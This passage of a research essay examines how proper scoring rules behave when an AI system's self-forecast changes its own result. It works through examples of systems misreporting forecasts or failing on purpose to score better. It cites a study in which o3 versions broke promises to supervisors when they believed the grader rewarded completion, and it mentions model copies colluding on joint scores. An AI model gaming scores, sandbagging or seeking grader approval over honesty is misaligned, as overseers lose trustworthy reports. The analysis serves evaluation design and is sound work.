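| 4 | 0.30 | Success | +0.70 |
| 5 | 0.53 | Failure | −0.53 |
| 6 | 0.38 | Success | +0.62 |
| 7 | 0.53 | Failure | −0.53 |
| 8 | 0.41 | Success | +0.59 |

Before the third task, for example, the weighted sum of errors is 1 − 2p, which is zero at 0.5. Later forecasts alternate between the two sides of the threshold and get closer to it, much like the forecasts of the model with the coin.

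*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) shows that the two approaches are closely related by deriving a result for randomised forecasts from the one for continuous stakes. *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (Vovk, 2007) uses the method to compete with advisers who adjust their advice after seeing the forecaster's prediction, provided the advice varies continuously with that prediction. An outside forecaster who reads a self-forecast before making its own would be an adviser of this kind.

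### Perdomo's result and its limits

Perdomo turns the sequential method into a single forecasting rule. The forecaster runs the method on n tasks and keeps the rule it was using at each step. For a new task, it picks one of these n rules at random and follows it. The forecast may affect the result in any way, even discontinuously, but it must not affect which tasks come up. The forecaster must also be able to try forecasts and observe the results.

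The guarantee covers a list of checks chosen in advance. Each check c gives a weight between −1 and 1 to every combination of a task x and a forecast p, and the rule passes if the weighted average error, E[c(x, p)(y − p)], is close to zero. A check that gives mathematics tasks a weight of 1 and all others 0, for instance, detects whether forecasts for mathematics are too high or too low on average. For K checks that vary continuously with the forecast, Perdomo shows that with probability 1 − δ every weighted average is at most

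√(K/n) + 4√((log K + log(1/δ))/n)

in size. For ten checks and 95% confidence, this bound falls to 0.05 after about 61,000 tasks. It is a worst-case figure, so fewer may be enough in practice.

Earlier methods for finding such forecasts generally required outcomes to change smoothly with the forecast. Perdomo points out that this excludes common uses of forecasts, such as school counsellors giving extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a cut-off.

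Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, as when a forecaster always predicts the average success rate. Perdomo constructs a case where the forecaster's own influence makes the outcomes hard to predict. The success rate is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast, so there is no fixed point. A forecaster who chooses randomly between 50% and a number very slightly above it can come arbitrarily close to passing every continuous check. But each result is close to a coin toss, and the Brier loss is about 0.25, roughly the worst that any constant forecast would get. A forecast of 0 would have led to a 1% success rate and a loss of only 0.01.

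Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should both steer outcomes and match them. This makes sense when a forecast is meant to change something, as when doctors predict heart disease to prevent it. It is bad advice for measuring ability, because we learn little about what a system can do when it forecasts 0 and then almost always fails.

This kind of calibration is also weak evidence of self-knowledge. The forecasts in the K29 table used only past forecasts and results, so an outsider could have produced them with a short program.

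### A forecaster asked about its own forecast

The threshold problem has a counterpart in logic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an idealised program, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day. These probabilities act as prices for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

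Choose a threshold p, a fraction strictly between 0 and 1. For each day n, construct a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when the inductor's probability for χₙ on day n is below p. Write Pₙ(χₙ) for that probability. The paradox-resistance theorem is that

Pₙ(χₙ) → p as n → ∞.

Suppose p is 0.3. If the inductor kept returning to a price of 0.2, the sentence would be true each time, and a trader could buy $1 shares for 20 cents. If it kept returning to 0.4, the sentence would be false each time, and a trader could sell worthless shares for 40 cents. So the price must approach 0.3. Near 0.3, traders cannot reliably exploit the sentence, because their strategies must vary continuously with the price and so cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at the threshold.

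The proof of the lower half of the result uses the product of a smoothed indicator of whether the price is below p and 1 minus the truth value of the sentence (1 if true, 0 if false). This product is always zero, because the sentence is true whenever the price is below p. A logical inductor's prices must eventually follow the same pattern, so the indicator times 1 minus the price must also approach zero. If the price stayed clearly below p on infinitely many days, that second product would repeatedly be at least 1 − p and could not approach zero.

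*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes a related approach by Paul Christiano. A system might be asked about a claim that is true only if the system gives it a probability below 30%. The system would answer "almost exactly 30%", and add that its probability has about a 30% chance of being slightly below 30% and a 70% chance of being slightly above. A randomising forecaster that succeeded only after forecasts below 30% would need the same proportions.

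The theorem gives no date by which the price comes close to p. The limit also depends only on the tester's threshold. A system that answered "30%" to such a question would have found that threshold without revealing anything about its ability.

In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (2021), Bowen argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement when faced with a similar puzzle. A tester could allow for this by accepting "no forecast would be true" as an answer. That answer is correct for the threshold rule and alerts the tester to a problem with the rule.

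### Several honest forecasts

In the bank-run example, the newspaper's system could honestly forecast 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. Each forecast also has the lowest expected Brier loss for a system that has already settled on it and ignores the effect of changing it. If such a system puts the chance of a run at 0.1, it expects a loss of 0.09 from forecasting 0.1 and 0.73 from forecasting 0.9. If it puts the chance at 0.9, the two losses are swapped.

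Philosophers have debated a similar problem about belief. Epistemic decision theory asks which degrees of belief best serve the goal of accuracy. In 2013, Hilary Greaves argued that this approach gives absurd advice when beliefs affect the facts. Konek and Levinstein discuss her most difficult case in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse and can read her mind. If her degree of belief that the first child is there is x, each of the ten will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x.

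| | Emily believes her eyes | Emily denies what she sees |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the first child is there | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that each of the ten comes out | 50% | 100% |
| Belief that each of the ten will come out | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier loss for the first child | 0 | 1 |
| Expected loss for the other ten | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Total expected loss** | **2.5** | **1** |

Emily can therefore improve her overall accuracy by denying something obvious. With this measure, the denial improves her accuracy whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse. Greaves took such cases to show that accuracy-based theories recommend irrational beliefs if they count the consequences of holding a belief.

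Konek and Levinstein reply that Greaves's argument confuses adopting a belief with having it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in his shopping, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record, so Konek and Levinstein judge them by how well they fit the world, not by how they change it. If Emily denied what she saw, she would know that believing in all eleven children was more accurate than her own beliefs. Getting herself to deny it might improve her accuracy, but she would be irrational while she denied it.

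Michael Caie argued that people should judge their degrees of belief only by their accuracy in situations that could occur if they held those degrees of belief, as Campbell-Moore (2016) explains in *Self-Referential Probability*. Campbell-Moore adapts an example from Greaves in which Alice's insecure boss will promote her only if her confidence in being promoted is below 50%.

Suppose Alice is 50% confident that she will be promoted and 50% confident that she won't. She isn't promoted, and her Brier loss over the two statements is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If she is 50% confident of promotion and 100% confident of no promotion, she still isn't promoted, but her loss is 0.25, the lowest possible with any combination. Under Caie's criterion, she should therefore hold degrees of belief that add up to 150%.

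Campbell-Moore shows that the criterion can also require negative degrees of belief, or different degrees of belief in logically equivalent statements. She recommends rejecting it and evaluating possible degrees of belief using the ones a person currently has. Testers have a practical reason to agree, since a system that reported a 50% chance of success and a 100% chance of failure would be useless for planning.

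The debate is not settled. In *When Propriety Is Improper*, Blackwell and Drucker (2017) argue that epistemic decision theory combines two projects, and that a norm they call Propriety, which most of the theory's results rely on, fails in one of them. *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a norm that takes account of what believing something would bring about, and compares it to Barnett's proposal that people may assert whatever would be sufficiently likely to be true if they asserted it. Honest self-forecasts meet a similar condition, but so do all three forecasts in the bank-run example.

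Neither side of the debate singles out one of the three forecasts. If accuracy is measured after the forecast has had its effect, 0.1 and 0.9 tie with an expected loss of 0.09 each, compared with 0.24 for 0.6. If the system judges each forecast from the belief that goes with it, all three pass. Publishing a forecast is also an act, so even on Konek and Levinstein's view, its effects matter to whether the newspaper should publish it. Depositors would much prefer 0.1 to 0.9, but for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

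### What a tester could ask for instead

A tester can ask what the result would be if the system made no forecast. This question has a single numerical answer whatever the shape of f, provided the tester sets a default for any decision that would depend on the forecast. The tester can check the answer by running the test without a forecast. Under the threshold rule, the answer is 30% if the model gets no tools by default and 70% if it does. The system doesn't need to know how it would react to its own forecast, but it does have to imagine not having made one. Christian and Mazor's results suggest that models do this badly when asked directly. The answer may also be wrong as a forecast of what happens once people have read it.

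Another option is to ask for a particular fixed point, such as the highest. For a system that can fail on purpose, the highest fixed point is its true ability, so asking for it is useful if the system cooperates. But the system has to know f well enough to find every fixed point, and f may have none.

The tester also has to specify exactly how to choose among fixed points, because rules that sound sensible can give different answers. Suppose the probability of a bank run would be 0.5 if the newspaper published nothing. The nearest fixed point is 0.6, but a newspaper that started at 0.5 and repeatedly revised its forecast would end at 0.1.

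Finally, the tester can ask for the whole function f, or at least for the expected success rate for each of several possible forecasts. Under the threshold rule, a correct answer would be "70% if I forecast less than 50%, and 30% otherwise". This answer is more useful than any single forecast, and it is true even though there is no fixed point. The table compares the correct answers in three of the examples.

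| Request | Tools for forecasts below 50% | Bank run | System that can fail on purpose, with an ability of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result without a forecast | 30%, if the default is no tools | Not determined by f | 80%, if it tries its best |
| Highest fixed point | None | 90% | 80% |
| Whole function | 70% below the threshold, 30% at or above it | The full curve | Same as the forecast up to 80%, then 80% |

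Forecasting the whole function, f, is the most demanding option for the system, which has to predict its performance in many hypothetical situations. Checking the answer also takes many runs, up to about 1,900 to measure the success rate after each of five planted forecasts to within five percentage points. But a tester who has f can calculate the fixed points and choose among them without relying on the system's choice. Perdomo contrasts his own method with his earlier work with Kim, which models how outcomes respond to each prediction. Such a model can be used to find the forecast that maximises the score, which calibration alone cannot do.

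A system's description of f can itself affect the result if the tester reads it and changes the rule for handing out tools. To prevent this, the tester can fix the rule before asking for the description and apply it only to the system's later forecast.

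## What ordinary scoring rules reward when the forecast moves the result

When a forecast affects its own result, a forecaster usually gets its best score by reporting something other than what it believes. It can give up a little accuracy to make the result easier to predict. Brier loss and the log score both reward this, and no other strictly proper scoring rule prevents it.

John McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring forecasts already stated the assumption that a forecast does not influence the result, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. Oesterheld and colleagues dropped that assumption and analysed a forecaster that knows the response function f, cares only about its expected score, and affects the result only through its forecast. A system that can also choose how well it performs has more options. The score-maximising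 forecast, which the literature calls "performatively optimal", is the one with the best expected score when its effect on the result is taken into account.

### Accuracy and predictability

It is convenient here to treat the score as a reward, so that higher is better. The quadratic score is 1 minus the Brier loss:

S(p, y) = 1 − (p − y)².

If the true probability of success is q, the expected score is

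S(p, q) = 1 − (p − q)² − q(1 − q).

Under the Brier loss, an ordinary forecaster can reduce only the penalty for inaccuracy, (p − q)², where p is the forecast and q is the success rate. If the forecast affects the success rate, so that q = f(p), the forecaster can also reduce the penalty for unpredictability, q(1 − q), by choosing a forecast that moves the success rate away from 50%, where this penalty is largest.

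Every strictly proper rule creates the same two pressures. Gneiting and Raftery showed that any such rule has the form

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G(p) is the expected score of a forecast p that is true, and g(p) is the slope of G at p. G must be strictly convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. For the quadratic score, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p) and g(p) = 2p − 1.

The expected score is the height, at the true probability q, of the line tangent to the graph of G at the forecast p. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so if q is fixed, the forecaster does best by forecasting p = q, where the tangent touches the curve at q. But a forecaster who can move q also has an incentive to move it to where the curve is high.

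Replacing q with f(p) and differentiating shows how the pressures combine:

d/dp S(p, f(p)) = g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The first term pulls the forecast towards the true success rate and is zero at a fixed point. The second term is the gain from moving the result. It is usually not zero at a fixed point, so the forecaster can usually improve its score there by changing its forecast slightly.

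### A worked case

Take the earlier model whose success rate is f(p) = 0.64 + 0.2p. Its only honest forecast is 0.80. Substituting f(p) for q in the quadratic score gives

S(p, f(p)) = 0.36 + 1.08p − 0.6p².

The slope of this expression is 1.08 − 1.2p, so the score rises with the forecast up to p = 0.90 and falls beyond it. A forecast of 0.90 therefore maximises the score.

| Forecast | True success rate | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Expected score |
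|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.0064 | 0.1716 | 0.8220 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.8400 |
| 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.0016 | 0.1539 | 0.8445 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.0064 | 0.1476 | 0.8460 |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.0256 | 0.1344 | 0.8400 |

The model scores best when it overstates its success rate by 8 points. Forecasting a 100% chance of success would score as well as forecasting honestly.

The first small exaggeration is barely penalized. Raising the forecast from 0.80 to 0.81 raises the success rate to 0.802. The inaccuracy worsens the score by 0.00006, while the more predictable result improves it by 0.0012, about 19 times as much. The penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration and the gain grows roughly in proportion to it, so they eventually balance.

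Allowing only round numbers doesn't remove the incentive. For a fixed success rate, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that a model limited to certain confidence values scores best under a suitable rule by choosing one of the two allowed values on either side of the true probability. If forecasts must be multiples of 10%, a model with a fixed success rate of 80% would therefore forecast 80%. But it would forecast 90% with this response function, even though a forecast of 80% would be exactly right.

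Under the log score, the best forecast is about 0.855, which produces a success rate of 0.811, so the forecast is 4.4 points too high instead of 8.

The direction of the error depends on f. Suppose the success rate were 0.96 − 0.2p, perhaps because testers gave more help after low forecasts. The only honest forecast would still be 0.80, but the quadratic score would be highest at a forecast of about 0.76, where the true success rate would be 0.81. The model would understate its ability to get the extra help, which makes success more certain.

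For a straight line with slope s below 0.5 and a fixed point at p*, the score-maximising forecast under the quadratic score is

p* + s(p* − 0.5)/(1 − 2s),

or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the formula gives a value outside that range. The distortion therefore grows with the strength of the influence and with the distance of the fixed point from 50%. In the invented experiment with planted forecasts, where f(p) = 0.44 + 0.10p, the best forecast is 48.75% and the fixed point is 48.9%, so the incentive hardly matters. With a fixed point of 80%, a slope of 0.29 is already enough to make a forecast of 100% the best choice.

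In a test, this kind of exaggeration would look like ordinary overconfidence. The overconfidence that Kaddour and others measured has a different immediate cause, because their models made forecasts in separate runs, where exaggerating could not improve the result.

The reward for exaggerating is also small. The scores for forecasts of 0.80 and 0.90 differ by 0.006 on average, while the score for a single attempt varies by several tenths. An experiment would need about 33,000 attempts with each forecast to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

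### When honesty gives the best score

A fixed point between 0 and 1 can be the score-maximising forecast only if g(p)f′(p) is zero there. This means that either f is flat at that point or G is at its lowest, which for the quadratic score happens at 50%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that both are coincidences in a precise sense. Suppose f is a random smooth curve, such as a Gaussian process (a standard way to generate random curves), whose height and slope at each point vary continuously, with no particular value having a positive probability. Then with probability 1, no fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 maximises the score. For one to do so, the curve would have to be exactly flat where it crosses the diagonal, or cross it exactly at the lowest point of G.

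Real response functions may not resemble random curves. A tester who collects the forecast in a separate run deliberately makes f flat, so an honest forecast scores best. Another exception is the earlier lottery, in which a model receives extra tools with probability 1 − p and succeeds at a rate of 0.7 − 0.4p. Its fixed point is 50%, which is also the forecast with the best score, because moving the result from there yields no first-order gain in the quadratic score.

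A tester could create an exception by adding a bonus or penalty that depends only on the outcome. The rule would stay strictly proper in the ordinary sense, because the change gives a forecaster that can't affect the outcome no reason to change its forecast. In the worked case, deducting 0.6 points for every success would make the honest forecast of 0.80 the best one. But the tester needs to know the fixed point to choose the right deduction, and would then have little use for the forecast.

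No single strictly proper scoring rule makes an accurate forecast score best for every response function f, even when the outcome's probability moves by less than the forecast does. To show this, Oesterheld and colleagues start with a world in which the probability always equals the forecast, so every forecast is accurate. The expected score of an accurate forecast, G, is strictly convex, so for any forecast p between 0 and 1, some other forecast p′ scores strictly better. They then shift f very slightly towards p, which makes p the only accurate forecast. This changes the score of p′ only slightly, so p′ still scores better than p, although it is now slightly inaccurate.

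### How large the error can be

Setting the derivative to zero gives the error of a score-maximising forecast between 0 and 1:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The error is the strength of the influence multiplied by a factor that depends only on the scoring rule. If f has a slope of at most L in either direction, the error is at most L/2 for the quadratic score and about 0.22L for the log score. In the worked case L is 0.2, so the limits are 10 points for the quadratic score and about 4.5 points for the log score. The actual errors were 8 and 4.4 points.

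A score-maximising forecast can be further from the fixed point than from the success rate it produces. In the worked case, the forecast of 0.90 is 8 points from the resulting success rate but 10 points from the fixed point, which is the honest forecast. If L is below 1, the distance to the fixed point is at most the forecast's error divided by 1 − L.

That second limit becomes useless as L approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a response function that starts near zero, rises with a slope of 0.97 and levels off at 0.8. The only honest forecast is the fixed point, 0.8, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.84. A forecast of 0 leads to a success rate of 2.4% and a higher expected score of 0.976. A tester would see that forecast as nearly accurate, even though it is 80 percentage points below the honest one.

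They also checked the limits numerically for two outcomes and straight lines with slopes from 0 to 1. For slopes up to 0.5, some fixed point produces an error as large as the limit allows. With a slope of 0.5 and a fixed point of 51%, for example, a forecast of 100% gets the highest quadratic score, although the true rate is then only 75.5%. The largest error shrinks on steeper lines because nearly every forecast comes close to being true.

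For forecasts over five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random response functions, which determine how a forecast affects the outcome probabilities. Each function paired every outcome with a random set of probabilities for all five outcomes. Forecasting an outcome with certainty produced the set paired with it, and any other forecast produced a weighted average of the five sets. They abandoned 52 cases that took longer than two minutes to solve.

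In the remaining 948 cases, the average distance between the score-maximising forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, which is about the error when one probability is 7 points too high and another 7 points too low. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the cases exceeded 0.138. The average distance from the forecast to the fixed point was 0.152. Errors correlated more strongly with how uneven the probabilities at the fixed point were (0.41) than with the strength of the forecast's influence (0.31).

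The random functions in these toy models let forecasts influence the result considerably, and nobody has shown that self-forecasts affect test results nearly as much. The simulations show that large errors don't require a specially chosen f, but they don't predict how large a real system's errors would be.

### Rules that limit the error

The error depends on g(p)/g′(p), so a tester might look for a rule that keeps this ratio small for every forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues found one for two outcomes. They let G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, so g(p) = e^(Kp) and the ratio is always 1/K. The error is then at most L/K, and the tester can make it as small as they like by raising K. With K = 20, the best forecast in the worked case falls from 0.90 to 0.8125, and the true rate at that forecast is 0.8025.

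The drawback is very uneven penalties. With K = 20, the rule penalizes a misreport of a given size about 22,000 times as heavily when the true success rate is 80% as when it is 30%. Halving the permitted error requires K = 40 and raises the factor to about 485 million. Training on this rule would give a system almost no incentive to forecast hard tasks well.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every rule with such a guarantee, the stakes must become exponentially more uneven as the permitted error shrinks. However, their theorem is a weak constraint at ordinary levels of precision. If L is 0.2 and the tester accepts an error of one point, it places no useful limit on how even the stakes could be between success rates of 25% and 75%. If the tester accepts only a tenth of a point, the stakes at those two rates must differ by a factor of at least 160. A rule with more even stakes than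 the exponential one may therefore exist for practical purposes.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given L. A single test question has three outcomes if the model can answer correctly, answer wrongly or skip it, and a total score out of 100 has 101 possible outcomes.

The proof treats G as the height of a landscape over a triangle that contains all possible forecasts for three outcomes. An honest forecaster's expected score is the height at its forecast. Height is constant along a contour line, and the direction of steepest ascent barely changes over a short stretch of it. Suppose that shifting the forecast along such a stretch moves the true probabilities uphill. The forecast becomes less accurate, which lowers the expected score slightly, but the uphill movement raises it by more. Every strictly convex landscape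 has a suitable stretch of contour, so every strictly proper rule has a response function under which an inaccurate forecast earns a higher expected score than an honest one. This construction doesn't work for two outcomes, because those forecasts lie on a line and there is no contour to move along.

The unavoidable errors established by this argument are small, at about 0.013L for weak influence, or a quarter of a percentage point when L is 0.2. The true minimum could be higher, since the proof isn't designed to find it. For a tester, the theorem mainly means that the search for a perfect rule will fail, so it is better to change the set-up. One option is to ask for forecasts that are conditional on what people do in response. Another, described in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), is to score forecasters against each other in a zero-sum contest.

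### Choosing among several fixed points

At a fixed point, the forecast equals the resulting probability of success, so its expected score is G(p). Since G is strictly convex, a fixed point between two others never has the best score of the three. If the rule also treats success and failure alike, as the quadratic and log scores do, G is lowest at 50% and rises equally on both sides, so the fixed point furthest from 50% has the best score.

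An ordinary scoring rule can reward a forecast that makes the model perform worse. Suppose a model gives up easily after forecasting below 50% and succeeds 10% of the time, but succeeds 80% of the time after forecasting 50% or more. Forecasts of 10% and 80% are both fixed points, because each matches the success rate it produces. Their expected quadratic scores are 0.91 and 0.84, so a model that maximised its score would forecast 10% and fail 90% of the time, when it could have succeeded 80% of the time.

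A bonus of more than 0.1 points for each success would reverse the preference, and the rule would still be strictly proper in the ordinary sense. But it would also make exaggeration slightly more attractive in other cases. In the worked case, a bonus of 0.1 raises the best forecast from 0.90 to about 0.92. The exponential rule needs no bonus because its G always rises with p, so it already favours the highest fixed point.

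In the bank-run example, the true forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected quadratic score of 0.91. The newspaper's system can score higher by forecasting a run with certainty, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% and the expected score 0.946. A system that chose forecasts only to maximise its expected score would therefore forecast a certain run. The log score would never reward that forecast, because a forecast of 100% risks an infinite penalty whenever the event might not happen.

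### Audits

People who depend on a forecaster can also audit it and punish misreporting. Alan Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* adds such audits to the model in which f is a weighted average of the forecast and the event's original probability. The forecaster's expected penalty from an audit rises with the gap between the two. The worked case has the same form of f, with a weight of 0.2 on the forecast and an original probability of 0.8.

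Audits reduce the exaggeration but don't eliminate it. Suppose the expected cost is k(p − 0.8)². The best forecast in the worked case becomes

0.8 + 0.12/(2k + 1.2).

Without audits (k = 0), this is 0.90. Lowering it to 0.81 requires k = 5.4, which makes the audit more than five times as severe as the quadratic score's own penalty for inaccuracy. No finite k lowers it to 0.80, because the expected penalty for a very small exaggeration is close to zero. Chan proves this for every strictly proper rule, except when the original probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

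Chan's solution is to give the forecaster a constant reward and rely on audits alone to encourage honest reporting. The forecaster then has nothing to gain from moving the result, and it minimises the audit penalty by reporting the original probability. This resembles paying an expert a salary and penalising misconduct. As Chan notes, it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an AI system, and the audit requires already knowing a good deal about the probability that the forecaster was supposed to supply.

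Chan's target also differs from an honest forecast in some cases. In a second model, confident forecasts pull the probability towards 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because they expect an easy win. If the original probability is 80% and the forecaster reports 80%, the true probability falls to about 69%. This forecast would pass the audit even though making it causes it to be wrong, and the audit would penalise the honest forecast of about 73%.

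### Do language models fit the assumptions?

The theory applies to a language model only if the model tries to maximise its score and knows how its forecast affects the result, and it isn't obvious that either condition holds.

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that it is hard to justify assuming that a language model has any particular goal, or to give it a credible incentive in a prompt. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition, with and without telling them they would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, mentioning the score changed the probabilities about as much as asking the same question again. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed considerably more.

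The first two models may have ignored the score, but the experiment can't show whether they did. A model's forecast could not affect whether the patient was ill, so a model that maximised its score would have reported what it actually believed, just like a model that was only trying to be accurate.

There is better evidence that training can make models pursue whatever they think a grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies got documents that described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, and others got documents that described the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could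 complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues caution that this tendency may depend on context, so a model might reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Choosing between two behaviours is also much easier than finding the best forecast for a given f. Still, developers use scoring rules as rewards, as Damani and colleagues did, and a model that pursues its grader's approval might choose its self-forecasts to win that approval. A model can also have reasons to exaggerate that are unrelated to accuracy. For example, it may need to state high confidence to get permission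 to act, a case that Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) analyse in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*.

The assumption that the forecaster knows f is the less plausible one for current models. Models described their own behaviour poorly in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, although asking the questions as paired comparisons raised the average correlation from 0.04 to 0.22. That is mildly encouraging for a forecaster that only needs to know whether a high forecast would help more than a low one, but the comparisons were not about the effects of forecasts.

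A model that doesn't know about its influence on the result has no reason to exaggerate, so partial knowledge can be worse than none. The model in the earlier example knows the slope of f but overestimates its success rate by 8 points throughout. Its honest forecast was 8 points too high, while the score-maximising forecast based on the same belief is 1.00, which is 16 points too high.

A tester could study the first assumption separately by supplying f. For example, the tester could tell a model that a random draw will decide an event, that the event's probability will be 64% plus a fifth of the model's forecast, and that the quadratic score will determine the model's reward. A model that aims for accuracy should answer 80%, and one that maximises its score should answer 90%. Repeating the test with different functions would show whether the answers follow the honest forecast or the best-scoring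 one.

Such a test resembles those in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), where a learning system can improve its performance either in the intended way or in a hidden way, by changing its own future data. A model may detect that the stated incentive is a test and give the answer the tester appears to want. Højmark and colleagues encountered this problem, which is partly why they used training documents instead of prompts. The test would also miss a model that had learned to exaggerate by trial and error during training, without representing f.

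## Scoring a system that can choose how well it does

A system that can fail on purpose chooses its result as well as its forecast. If it makes both choices to maximize its score under a strictly proper scoring rule, its forecast will be accurate. But the rule may also give it a reason to fail, because deliberate failure is easy to predict. A large enough reward for correct answers removes that reason.

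### Choosing a forecast and an action together

Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, analysed this problem for people who do small jobs online. In their example, a company wants a photograph of a place and asks a worker how likely she is to take it in the daytime instead of at night. She decides the next day, once she has seen the weather. The table shows what each choice is worth to her, excluding any payment for the forecast.

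| | Sunny (70% likely) | Cloudy (20%) | Rainy (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Without a payment, no plan is better for her than going in the daytime unless it rains, which makes a daytime photograph 90% likely. But the company also pays her for her forecast, using a strictly proper rule called the spherical score. The next table compares that plan with going in the daytime whatever the weather, for two maximum payments.

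| Plan and forecast | Value of the work | Total if the maximum payment is 5 | Total if it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime unless it rains, forecast 90% | 8.80 | 13.33 | 17.86 |
| Always daytime, forecast 100% | 8.00 | 13.00 | 18.00 |

With the smaller payment, she keeps her original plan. With the larger one, she forecasts 100% and goes out in the rain, which loses her 8 points on a rainy day but makes her perfectly predictable. She switches at a maximum payment of about 8.5.

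Her forecast is true in both cases. Oka and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper rule, the forecast with the best expected total is self-fulfilling, meaning that it matches the worker's plan and she still wants to follow that plan after she sees the weather. Under any other rule, some worker's best forecast is not self-fulfilling. The value a worker gives up to be more predictable never exceeds the maximum payment.

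This is consistent with the earlier finding that score-maximising forecasts are usually untrue when f is given, because the worker can correct an untrue forecast without changing her plan. A strictly proper rule always gives her a higher expected score for doing so. When f is given, correcting the forecast also changes the success rate, which may make the result harder to predict. Both kinds of forecaster score better when the result is more predictable, but the worker can make it more predictable by changing what she does, whereas a forecaster with a given f can do so only by misreporting.

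The worker can find a self-fulfilling forecast by repeated revision. She starts with any forecast, works out her best action in each kind of weather given the payments that forecast leads to, and replaces the forecast with the probabilities that follow from those actions. Revision always ends here, because each round raises her expected total and she has a limited number of plans, whereas with a given f it can go on forever. In simulations with four to eight possible actions, revision took about two rounds and reached more than 92% of the best possible total.

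Revision can also end at a forecast that is accurate but doesn't give the highest total. If the maximum payment is 9, forecasts of 90% and 100% are both self-fulfilling, but 100% gives a slightly higher total.

### Scoring only the forecast

An AI system that aims only to minimise its Brier loss has a stronger incentive to change its behaviour than the photographer does, because it gains nothing from the work itself. If it can solve a task 60% of the time, an honest attempt with a forecast of 60% has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Leaving the answer blank and forecasting 0% reduces the loss to zero.

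Overconfidence makes it hard for a system to hit a target score, but it doesn't prevent the system from forecasting a score of zero and then leaving every answer blank. Deliberate failure is harder on multiple-choice questions that the system can't skip, because it has to identify wrong answers.

The same problem arises when programmers forecast how long their work will take. In *Predicting Your Own Effort*, Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012) looked for scoring rules that reward both an accurate forecast and a worker's best effort. Suppose a task takes either 4 or 8 days at full speed, with equal probability, and the penalty is the squared error in days. An honest forecast of 6 days always receives a penalty of 4 points. A programmer who forecasts 8 days can avoid any penalty by delivering on day 8, even when the work is ready on day 4.

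Bacon and colleagues' solution is to subtract a penalty for each day taken, large enough that taking longer always lowers the score, whatever the forecast was. In this example, with a penalty of more than 2 points per day, the system scores better by forecasting honestly and working at full speed. If no task can take more than 10 days, a penalty of 20 points per day is large enough for every task and forecast. The penalty doesn't distort the forecast, because it depends only on the time taken.

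They also consider a manager who makes the forecast using information from the worker. If the rules reward the manager for accuracy and the worker for finishing ahead of the forecast, both can gain if they agree on a long forecast and the worker slows down to match it. To prevent this, both scores must reward accurate forecasts, and the combined score must not rise when the work takes longer. Testers face a similar risk if one copy of a model forecasts another copy's work and both try to raise their joint score.

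Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, studied the problem in prediction markets, where people can profit from forecasting events they might be able to cause. For instance, a company's internal market on whether a product launch will succeed could reward an employee for sabotaging it. Shi and colleagues identified all the proper scoring rules that are "principal-aligned", meaning that they never reward actions harmful to the organiser.

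They also found that with n forecasters, the organiser may have to pay roughly n times as much under a rule with this protection as under one without it. Intuitively, any of the forecasters might be able to sabotage the launch, so each needs a separate stake in its success. The extra payment matters less when training an AI system, because the reward is only a number.

### Adding a reward for correct answers

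A tester can apply the same idea to a single task by giving w points for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier loss. Let a be the system's ability, meaning its success rate when it tries its best. The system can choose any success rate q from 0 to a, and its best forecast is then q. Its expected reward is

wq − q(1 − q) = q(w − 1 + q).

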